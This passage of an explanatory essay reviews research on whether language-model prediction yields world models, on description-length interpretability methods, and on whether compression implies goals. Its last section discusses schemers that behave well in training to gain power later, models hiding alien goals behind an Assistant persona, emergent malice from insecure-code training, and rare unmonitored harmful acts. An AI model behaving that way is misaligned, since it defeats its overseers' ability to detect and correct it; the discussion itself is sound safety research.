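Vafa and colleagues wrote a program to reconstruct the street map implied by 6,400 of the models' routes. The program used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk model, the reconstructed map had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. They also inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just occasional slips by a system with a good map.

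Detours had the most practical effect. At each step, with some probability, the researchers replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The figures are the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
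| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

In a harsher version, each detour took the legal direction that the model had ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the shortest-route model's success rate fell from 99% to 66%. The average training route had about 38 directions, and about 32% of routes of that length would include at least one detour. That is close to the 34% that failed, which suggests that the model hardly ever recovered from a detour.

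### How good predictions can hide a bad map

The same paper explains this with a version of Connect Four. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. The model contains no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 disks, its predictions are legal in over 99% of positions.

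Its loss can be nearly perfect too. If the players choose columns at random, no predictor can use fewer than log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits per move on average until a column fills up. This model uses exactly that many, so ignoring the board doesn't raise its loss until late in the game.

The taxi models are in a similar position. Drivers on a shortest route never take a wrong turn, so a model trained on such routes gets almost no feedback on what it would predict after one. Held-out routes of the same kind don't contain wrong turns either. The model's errors fall mostly on cases that are rare in both training and test data, so they barely affect the average loss. When Vafa and colleagues chose starts and destinations at random across the city, instead of in the usual proportions, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%.

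Testing only the next move misses more errors, because two places often allow the same next move and differ only several moves later. The random-walk model was consistent in every case when the test covered just the next direction, but in only half of the cases when it covered longer continuations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, a 2026 paper, uses the taxi routes to test models trained to predict several tokens at once, which should make training more sensitive to such differences.

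Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model would have the whole map if it could tell exactly which next moves are legal after every possible sequence. So in this setting, Sutskever's argument holds for a model that predicts perfectly in all circumstances. But a model can predict common data almost perfectly without being close to having the map.

The kind of data seems to matter more than how well a model predicts it. The start and destination almost determine a shortest route, but nobody can predict the next turn in a random walk. The random-walk model must therefore have had a higher loss on its own kind of data than the shortest-route model had on its own, yet its map was far better. It was also larger than the shortest-route model and trained on about 40 times as many tokens. But the model trained on routes with traffic handled detours no better than the shortest-route model, even though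 it was as large as the random-walk model and trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model.

### Board positions inside Othello models

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Transformers on lists of moves, without showing them the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from a model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model began to predict moves that were legal in the new position. The second result is stronger evidence than the first because it shows that the model used this information to predict moves.

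These models also produced the best result in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study. One model was trained on randomly generated games and another on championship games. The random-game model treated different routes to the same board consistently 98% of the time, while the championship model almost never did. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game model's games stayed legal throughout, compared with 5% of the championship model's. Championship players avoid most of the positions that random play produces, so learning the rules for those positions would have improved the championship model's predictions in training far less.

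Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in general-purpose language models, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. Its perfect score did not reveal this inconsistency. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do much better.

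### Did a model of planetary orbits find Newton's law?

Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately without knowing why they moved as they did. Newton's law of gravity explained the orbits and also applied to comets, tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a Transformer could go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. They trained it on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

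To find out what the model had learned, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave several possible. For Othello, the test works like this:

1. Choose a world model to look for and define its states. Here each state is a position of the pieces on the board.
2. Make up many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. Each board gets a random label, 0 or 1, and all lists of moves that lead to that board share its label.
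3. For each task, train a new copy of the model on 100 examples.
4. Record each copy's answers for other lists of moves.
5. Compare the answers across all the tasks. Two lists that lead to the same board should nearly always get the same answer. Two that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

The labels are random, so no answer for an unseen board is wrong. The test measures only which inputs the model treats as alike when it has little information. For orbits, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, and the tasks use simple formulas instead of random labels. Vafa and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of a learner that was given the true state.

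The orbit model did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. The researchers then trained it to predict gravitational force, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and didn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from the learner that received the true state.

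Three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly in a smaller version of the test. They received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise that it applied.

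In the same study, Othello models chose legal moves at least 99% of the time but did poorly on the probe. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to draw the board, the drawings often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The models seemed to have learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move, which is all the loss rewards.

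But the probe may make the Othello models look worse than they are. The pretrained Transformer did no better on the probe than a Transformer with random starting weights. On a more ordinary task, identifying which player had more pieces, pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. Pretraining had clearly taught the model something about the board that was useful for new tasks.

### Two challenges from 2026

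In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit test damaged what it was supposed to measure, because training a model on a new task changes its weights and can overwrite what it learned before. They repeated the experiment without changing the weights, using a simple linear formula to estimate force from the model's internal activity. In 50 tests under unfamiliar conditions, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the model's own predictions after the additional training.

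A linear formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached 0.45, so the model had already done much of the force calculation. The extra training used stars of a single mass, which, according to Internò and colleagues, led the model to discard information about speed and distance. They also found the opposite problem in simulations of exploding stars. The original models predicted badly and the linear formula recovered almost no information, but training all the weights reduced the error in estimating energy from about 140% to 18%. A test that retrains a model can therefore hide what the model knew or teach it something new.

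This makes the original failure less conclusive, but it doesn't show that the model used Newton's law. The linear estimates were still off by about 25% on average. A formula of this kind shows that a researcher who knows what to look for can extract the information, while the Othello experiment also showed that changing the information changed the model's predictions. Anyone who wanted to use the orbit model for a new problem would probably retrain it much as Vafa and colleagues did, and get similarly bad results.

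Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the model had only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity.

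Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, in a simpler set of orbits, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse (Kepler's way of describing an orbit) almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. Two positions are enough in principle because, in Newton's mechanics, the last two determine the next one.

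The model given 100 positions also made better predictions, so choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would have meant choosing the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. An ellipse fits these orbits as well as the law of gravity does, and would fail only in situations missing from the data, such as a second star passing nearby. To get the Newtonian model, the researchers had to restrict its input, and they chose the restriction because they already knew the physics.

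### Writing the shortest program

A language model can compress a sequence without stating the pattern in it, because the receiver has the same model. In *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model must state the pattern by trying to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence of numbers. The sequences come from speech recordings, Wikipedia and human DNA, or from short artificial programs that do things like count upwards, repeat a number or interleave two lists.

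GPT-4o wrote a correct program for only 45% of the artificial sequences, and Llama 3.1 405B for 33%. On the real data, GPT-4o's results ranged from 36% for one type of audio to 84% for another. A program that simply contained the whole sequence and printed it would have counted as correct, so many of these failures were plain mistakes. Even GPT-4o's correct programs took more space on average than compressing the sequence with gzip, by 65% for the artificial sequences. (This is partly because the test used gzip to measure the programs, and gzip isn't designed for short pieces of Python.)

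Yoran and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million pairs of artificial sequences and programs. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs that took about 56% as much space as gzip's output. On real data, it solved at most 0.1%. This is the kind of result we would expect if Chollet's objection is right, because the model learned a skill that didn't carry over to other data.

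The artificial sequences are the fairer test of understanding because each is designed to have a short program that produces it. A 128-byte piece of a speech recording may have no description much shorter than itself, so a model's failure to find one is weak evidence about how well it understands speech.

The published scores are for models from 2024. Language models have become much better programmers since then, so the scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. The test's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, lists an accuracy of 69.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, but this is apparently a labelling mistake, because the paper gives that figure for GPT-4o on high-quality audio.

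### How people and models divide up concepts

If understanding were simply compression, we might expect people's concepts to be highly compressed. Calling both a robin and a penguin a "bird" takes less information than describing each separately, but it loses the differences between them. Psychologists have long collected data on how people sort things into such categories and how typical of its category they consider each thing. To test this expectation, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared these data with groups formed from language models' internal representations of the same words.

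The score for each set of groups was the sum of the information needed to specify an item's group and the differences between items lost within each group, so lower scores were better. The models' groups broadly matched human categories and scored better than them. But the models poorly represented how typical people consider each item to be, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

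People compress less well by this measure, but that doesn't seem to mean they understand birds less well. People also use concepts to decide what to expect from an animal, explain it to a child, or notice when something is unusual, and the extra detail in their concepts probably helps them do so. But the comparison used representations of single words, so it may have missed distinctions that the models make when they process whole sentences.

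## Can description length show what is inside a network?

Tests of behaviour can show that a model's map of Manhattan is wrong, but not how the model stores that map. Researchers study this by examining the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Several of their methods use the description length of a set of labels, the activations, the weights or an explanation of how the network works, rather than that of the text. Code length helps them choose between rival explanations, but a short explanation can leave out part of what the network does, and a complete one can be too long to use.

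### Reading labels from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. An accurate probe may have learned the answers itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "table" might always count as a verb. The network never learned these tags, but a probe can memorise the tag for each word.

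Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send a property's labels to someone who already has the network's activations. One of their two methods is the prequential code, which they call the online code. It trains a probe on the labels already sent and uses the probe's predictions to encode the next ones. If the property is easy to read from the activations, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits.

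The test used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 950,000 words, each labeled with one of 45 parts of speech. Without a model, the labels would take about 5.2 million bits. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and the next two layers add the context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
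|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had a shorter code length in all ten.

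Their other method, the variational code, counts the bits for the probe's weights and removes neurons that add more bits than they save. The probe started with 1,000 neurons in each of its two hidden layers. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results, unlike in Blier and Ollivier's image experiments, where the variational code was much longer.

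Code length also separated a trained network from an untrained one. On a similar tagging task, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy with ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% after the researchers replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones. The code length was 192,000 bits with the trained weights and 294,000 bits with the random ones.

A short code here means that the property is easy to extract from the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, so the Othello researchers also changed the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed.

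### Choosing a dictionary of features

A researcher who trains a probe must choose in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that instead learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, will represent one recognisable concept, such as legal language.

They usually prefer dictionaries that need few active features to reproduce the activations well. Taken to an extreme, this favours a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible input, which needs only one active feature at a time but explains nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description instead. For each token, the sender must say which features are active and how strongly:

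bits per token ≈ active features × (bits for each strength + log₂ of the dictionary size)

An autoencoder for GPT-2 had a dictionary of 25,000 features, of which about 65 were active at a time. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits to record its strength, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. If the dictionary instead had an entry for every possible 128-token text, the same formula would give about 2,000 bits, almost all of them used to identify the active entry.

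The comparison with the direct method slightly favors the autoencoder, because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations. The receiver also needs the dictionary, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The autoencoder saves nearly 4,000 bits per token, so the total saving exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens.

Description length also helps decide when to split a feature. Suppose "French" and "legal" each apply to 10% of tokens, independently, so both apply to 1%. One dictionary has these two features, and another has three: French but not legal, legal but not French, and both. The second always has fewer active features on average, here 0.19 per token instead of 0.20. But stating which features are active takes 0.954 bits per token with the second dictionary and 0.938 with the first, so the extra feature isn't worth having.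 If nearly all the French text were legal text, so that both applied to 9% of tokens, the three-feature dictionary would take only 0.598 bits and be the better choice.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST's handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Those with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned what looked like whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. A person might choose these parts too, but MNIST is one simple dataset and the researchers judged the features by eye.

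They don't think a short code is enough to make an explanation readable, so they also require that people can understand each feature without first checking which others are active. Without this requirement, the shortest description of the activations could be as hard to read as a .zip file.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation of a model by using it to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee, rather than in bits. A good explanation should let them skip most of the checking.

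Researchers trained 151 small Transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The method the models use is easy to describe. They attend most to the largest number and copy it. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without using this explanation. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on all the others. Even shorter proofs also use the attention pattern, grouping many small numbers and assuming the worst case for each group.

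| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, but their guarantees are weaker. The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantees weaken because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

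These small errors can add up quickly, even though the main attention pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one and the rest seems safe to ignore. The pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. In the real models, the errors mostly don't combine like that, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

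A proof that guarantees nothing can be arbitrarily short, so proof length is informative only together with the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. They acknowledge that their proofs led to no new kind of insight and covered only one-layer models that lack some standard parts of a Transformer.

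### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a method for explaining a network by splitting its weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description, per example, of its behaviour on the training data. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

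A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights. The simplest kind of component takes only 2,000 numbers, one for each row and one for each column, and each of its entries is the product of its row's number and its column's number. If a network has 1,000 components and uses five for a particular input, naming those five takes at most 50 bits. The account of what happens on one input is therefore short, even if the full list of components is very long.

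In practice, the method minimises stand-ins for these bit counts. It estimates how much each component matters for an input, adds up the most important ones, and trains their sum to match the whole network's output. It also penalises complex components.

A network's weights can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so a decomposition can add up to the right weights and still be wrong. A more demanding test is whether the network still gives the same output after researchers remove the components that supposedly don't matter. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a successor, uses such removals to learn which components are important.

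This can still fail if two components do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both may look unimportant, but removing both breaks the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a search for the most harmful removals and a further pressure towards simplicity, and extends the approach to language models trained on natural text. Earlier work was mostly on toy models, though one study decomposed parts of a larger one.

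### Measuring a whole network

The methods so far describe individual parts or mechanisms. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, instead measure how efficiently a whole network represents text. They treat training as lossy compression, which throws some information away, as an MP3 file does with sounds that people can't hear. An efficient network would keep only what helps it predict the text that follows. Their score for this is:

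optimality = information about the following text ÷ information about the preceding text

If the activations held 4 bits of information about the preceding text and 3 about the following text, the score would be 0.75. A score of 1 would mean that the network keeps only information that helps predict the following text. The researchers can't calculate the score for long passages, so they use sequences of one to four tokens. They estimate the information from the directions of the activations, averaged over all the network's layers, for 10,000 samples of web text.

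In OLMo 2 7B, information about the following text rose early in training. Later, the model discarded information about the preceding text, and its score approached 1. The 1-billion-parameter version went through only the first phase and moved slowly away from the optimum.

Across 47 open models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the following text had almost no correlation by itself (0.08), so how little other information the model keeps seems to matter more. But a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' rankings. Huang and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, −0.93, between benchmark scores and ordinary bits per character. They used different models and tests, but these results give no sign that optimality, which is measured from a network's activations, predicts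 ability better than the network's loss does.

Optimality also had no clear correlation with how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). That ability correlated better (0.39) with how much information the activations contain about whether people preferred or rejected an answer. The amount of this information also correlated with the average benchmark score (0.76). Post-training increased it in the Llama models and in Gemma 3, but not consistently in earlier Gemma models.

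Conklin and colleagues offer their estimates as a way to compare models on the same text, not as true amounts of information. Some estimates for four-token sequences exceeded the supposed maximum, which they attribute to sparse data and to all the models being close to that maximum. They also cite earlier research on smaller networks, which found that the later compression phase can depend on a detail of network design and isn't always necessary for generalisation.

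*Compressibility Measures Complexity* measures how much information the weights contain, using singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different weights give the same predictions. For n examples, the extra code length needed because the receiver doesn't know the true probabilities is approximately:

extra bits ≈ λ × log₂ n

Here λ is the learning coefficient, which is half the number of parameters in a well-behaved statistical model and less than half in a neural network. If a model has two parameters and its loss may increase by at most 1/1024, specifying the parameters takes about 10 bits when both matter (λ = 1) but about 5 when one of them has no effect (λ = ½).

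Nobody knows the true λ of a large Transformer, so the researchers estimate it by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. To check the estimates, they rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training, more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding to stay within that limit. The relationship was almost exactly linear for much of training (R² = 0.98), although the fit leaves out some stages. The estimates also depend heavily on the method's settings.

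A measure such as λ might distinguish a network that has memorised its data from one with the same loss that has found a general rule, since memorising takes more information. But it doesn't show what the information is about, so a network that plays chess and one that calculates taxes could have the same λ.

### Short explanations and faithful ones

"Pay attention to the largest number and copy it" is a good explanation of Gross and colleagues' models, but it isn't quite true. The models copy numbers below about 7 unreliably, which matters when all four numbers in the input are that small. This happens in about 0.01% of inputs. Adding this exception makes the explanation longer and barely changes its average accuracy, but it may be the most important part for someone worried about rare failures.

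A complete list of the weights would include every exception, but could also be misleading. A network represents many more features than it has separate channels to carry them, so connections form between unrelated features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures how much each of these connections affects the output of a one-layer Transformer and whether it helps. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Leaving these out gives a shorter and clearer description of what the model does on ordinary text, but that description might fail on an unusual input that activates both features in an omitted connection.

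Some researchers think networks are easier to describe than this suggests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons have concise descriptions that help predict when they will be active. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, their colleague at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study networks without training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

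Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to do two unrelated things if we describe it by its inputs, but if we describe it by its output, it just adds the word "John". The length of the description depends on the language we choose, as with the guarantees for generalisation.

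Short descriptions of a network's parts don't add up to a short description of the whole network. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. If a network has half a million neurons and each takes ten words to describe, the full list of descriptions is five million words long, and it doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

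Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Part of Anthropic's reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss something. The team therefore wants better monitors that inspect activations directly. Such a monitor can be useful without a full description of the network if it reliably detects the target behaviour.

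## Would rising compression scores show that a model has coherent goals?

One reason to want such monitors is that a capable model might pursue goals its developers never intended. There is an appealing argument that a compression score could warn of this. People write with goals in mind, so a model has to represent those goals to predict what they write, and it represents them more accurately as its loss falls. On this argument, the model must eventually have goals of its own and pursue them consistently.

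Most of this argument is plausible, but it doesn't follow that rising compression scores would show that a model has coherent goals. A coherent goal is a stable preference over outcomes that explains a system's choices across many different situations. A chess program that plays to win from any position has one. But a system can describe a goal without having it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's plans in detail without wanting anyone dead.

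### What the loss rewards

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text. Suppose that in a certain kind of news report, a proposed law passes 30% of the time. A model that gives "passed" a probability of 0.3 needs 0.88 bits on average to encode the result. A model biased toward the law passing, which gave it a probability of 0.5, would need 1 bit. The loss doesn't depend on whether the law is a good one, and the model's predictions can't affect whether it passes, because the report already exists when training begins.

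A preference that biases a model's predictions therefore makes its score worse. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) wrote an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose an AI's task, either a simple dice problem or a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave both sides about the same probability. If the coin is fair, encoding the result takes 1 bit with a predictor that gives each side a probability of 1/2, but an average of 3.4 bits with Sonnet 4.5's probabilities.

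But a goal doesn't have to distort predictions. A meteorologist who hates rain can forecast it as accurately as one who doesn't care. So a model with a low loss can still have goals, although pretraining doesn't directly train it to have them.

A system can also have a goal without compressing text well. As Marks and colleagues point out, networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without human games to imitate. These programs consistently play to win, but they would be useless for compressing text.

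### Many characters in one model

Predicting a story requires some grasp of what its characters want. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, Linda asks a former coworker, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Sonnet 4.5's base model has David write her a lukewarm reference. That makes sense only because he wants the job, so the model must represent his desire in some form. But it would presumably just as readily continue a story in which Linda outwits David.

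To compress transcripts of chess games between beginners, a model has to predict their blunders. As its loss falls, it will make more realistic blunders when it continues a beginners' game and play better when it continues a game between grandmasters. We can't explain both changes by saying that the model is trying to win.

Some AI safety researchers describe a base model as a simulator that can produce many characters, some of which pursue goals, without sharing any of those goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about chatbots, comparing them to an improvising actor who doesn't settle on a character in advance. The model keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows that range as the conversation continues.

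For example, a model might begin by treating a speaker as equally likely to be an honest financial adviser or a swindler. The speaker then says something that a swindler would be four times as likely to say as an honest adviser. The probability that the speaker is a swindler rises to 80%, and the model's next words become more like a swindler's. If the next line is more typical of an honest adviser, the probability falls again. The model's output serves the swindler's goal only while the text makes a swindler likely.

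A model that compresses text better should be able to write characters whose plans are more detailed and stay consistent for longer. This links compression to goal-directed behaviour, and it can be dangerous, since a model that convincingly imitates a swindler can swindle people. But being able to imitate many different goals well isn't the same as having a stable preference of one's own.

According to Marks and colleagues, a base model has learned to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why some training has surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. A character who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. Training on the same examples didn't have this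 effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

Researchers have also found a direction in models' activations that indicates how much a character resembles the Assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent people with traits like the Assistant's. Post-training apparently built the Assistant from representations the base models already had.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a finished system's goal-directed behaviour. The network might only run the character, in which case any goals belong to the character. At the other extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant to hide them. Or post-training might teach the network to switch between characters in whatever way keeps users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

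The coin tosses count against the idea that the network is only an engine, because the preference appeared in the user's part of the conversation, where the Assistant wasn't speaking. But outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text much as base models do. Given a request for a poem about cats outside that format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and completed the file. This makes it less likely that a hidden agent is always active. The base model's loss can't help settle the question, because these accounts differ over what happens after pretraining.

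### Twenty bits in a billion tokens

A model that did something harmful in rare circumstances could still have an excellent compression score. Suppose a situation comes up once in a billion tokens, and the model gives the normal continuation a probability a million times lower than it should, because it nearly always does something else there. The normal continuation then takes about 20 extra bits to encode, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Averaged over a billion tokens, this raises the loss by 0.00000002 bits per token. OpenAI's published losses fell from 0.91 to 0.76. If those losses are in nats, that fall is about ten million times larger than the increase from the harmful behavior.

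A test file of 100 million tokens has only about a one in ten chance of containing this situation. A much larger file wouldn't solve the problem, because other differences between models would hide the effect. With random differences of half a bit per token, as in the earlier example, we would need about 2.5 quadrillion tokens to detect an average difference this small. That is more than 150 times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

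The harmful behaviour might not affect the score at all, because a test file contains only existing text and the behaviour might occur in a new situation. For example, an AI agent might find an administrator's password during a task that nobody is monitoring. If nothing like this appears in the file, two models can have the same loss and act in opposite ways when it happens. The taxi models similarly predicted ordinary routes almost perfectly but failed after a single detour.

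If we think of such a situation in advance, we can test the model in it directly. But then we learn how the model behaves from that test, and its average loss on ordinary text adds very little.

### Is a goal shorter than a list of rules?

A better argument for a link between compression and goals uses the length of the model's description instead of its loss. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues point out that a task with many different situations may require very complicated behaviour. A network could store a separate rule for each situation, or it could store a goal and a general search procedure that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the one that best serves the goal. If training favours short descriptions, it may favour the search procedure, because a goal and one procedure can be shorter to describe than many separate rules.

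Suppose a network stores a separate 100-bit rule for each of 10,000 situations. The rules take a million bits. A design that instead stores a 50,000-bit search procedure and a 100-bit goal is about 20 times shorter, provided that the network already has a model of the world for predicting results. The advantage grows with the number of situations.

This calculation leaves out the computing time that search takes whenever the network uses it. Direct rules can take more space than search but work faster. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so a long search may not fit. Reasoning models partly avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps, but they learn to do so effectively mainly in post-training.

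Having a search procedure is also different from having a goal. A model would predict text better if it could work out what a character would do to get a job, what a rival would do to stop him, and what a chess grandmaster would do to win. A single planning procedure could serve all three cases, with the text supplying a different goal each time. The pressure for short descriptions might therefore produce a very capable planner with no fixed goal.

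In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce schemers, models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal could motivate this behavior, so training might settle on whichever of these goals is simplest to specify. The goal of doing what the developers intend could take more bits to specify than that one.

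A complex goal may take few extra bits to describe, because a model that already understands the world only has to point to the right concepts. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a goal that combines three concepts would take 60 bits and a goal with one concept would take 20. That 40-bit difference is tiny in a network whose full description takes billions of bits. But Solomonoff's weighting would make the shorter goal about a trillion times as likely to begin with. Whether the 40 bits matter depends on how closely real training follows such a weighting, and there is no evidence that it follows one nearly this precisely.

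In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised the related argument that training will probably produce a scheming model because many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They replied that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, but training regularly finds ones that succeed. Counting the possibilities is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find.

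They also doubted that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill in different ways without changing the rest of the network. They saw goals as a useful way to describe patterns of behaviour. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask which goal takes the fewest bits without asking what behaviour training has reinforced.

Hubinger answered that the argument should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions then count for more, because more weight settings produce them, and the argument no longer predicts that networks will fail to generalise. This is a good reply to the comparison with generalisation, but it doesn't show that schemers are simpler than the alternatives when both are described in a real network's weights.

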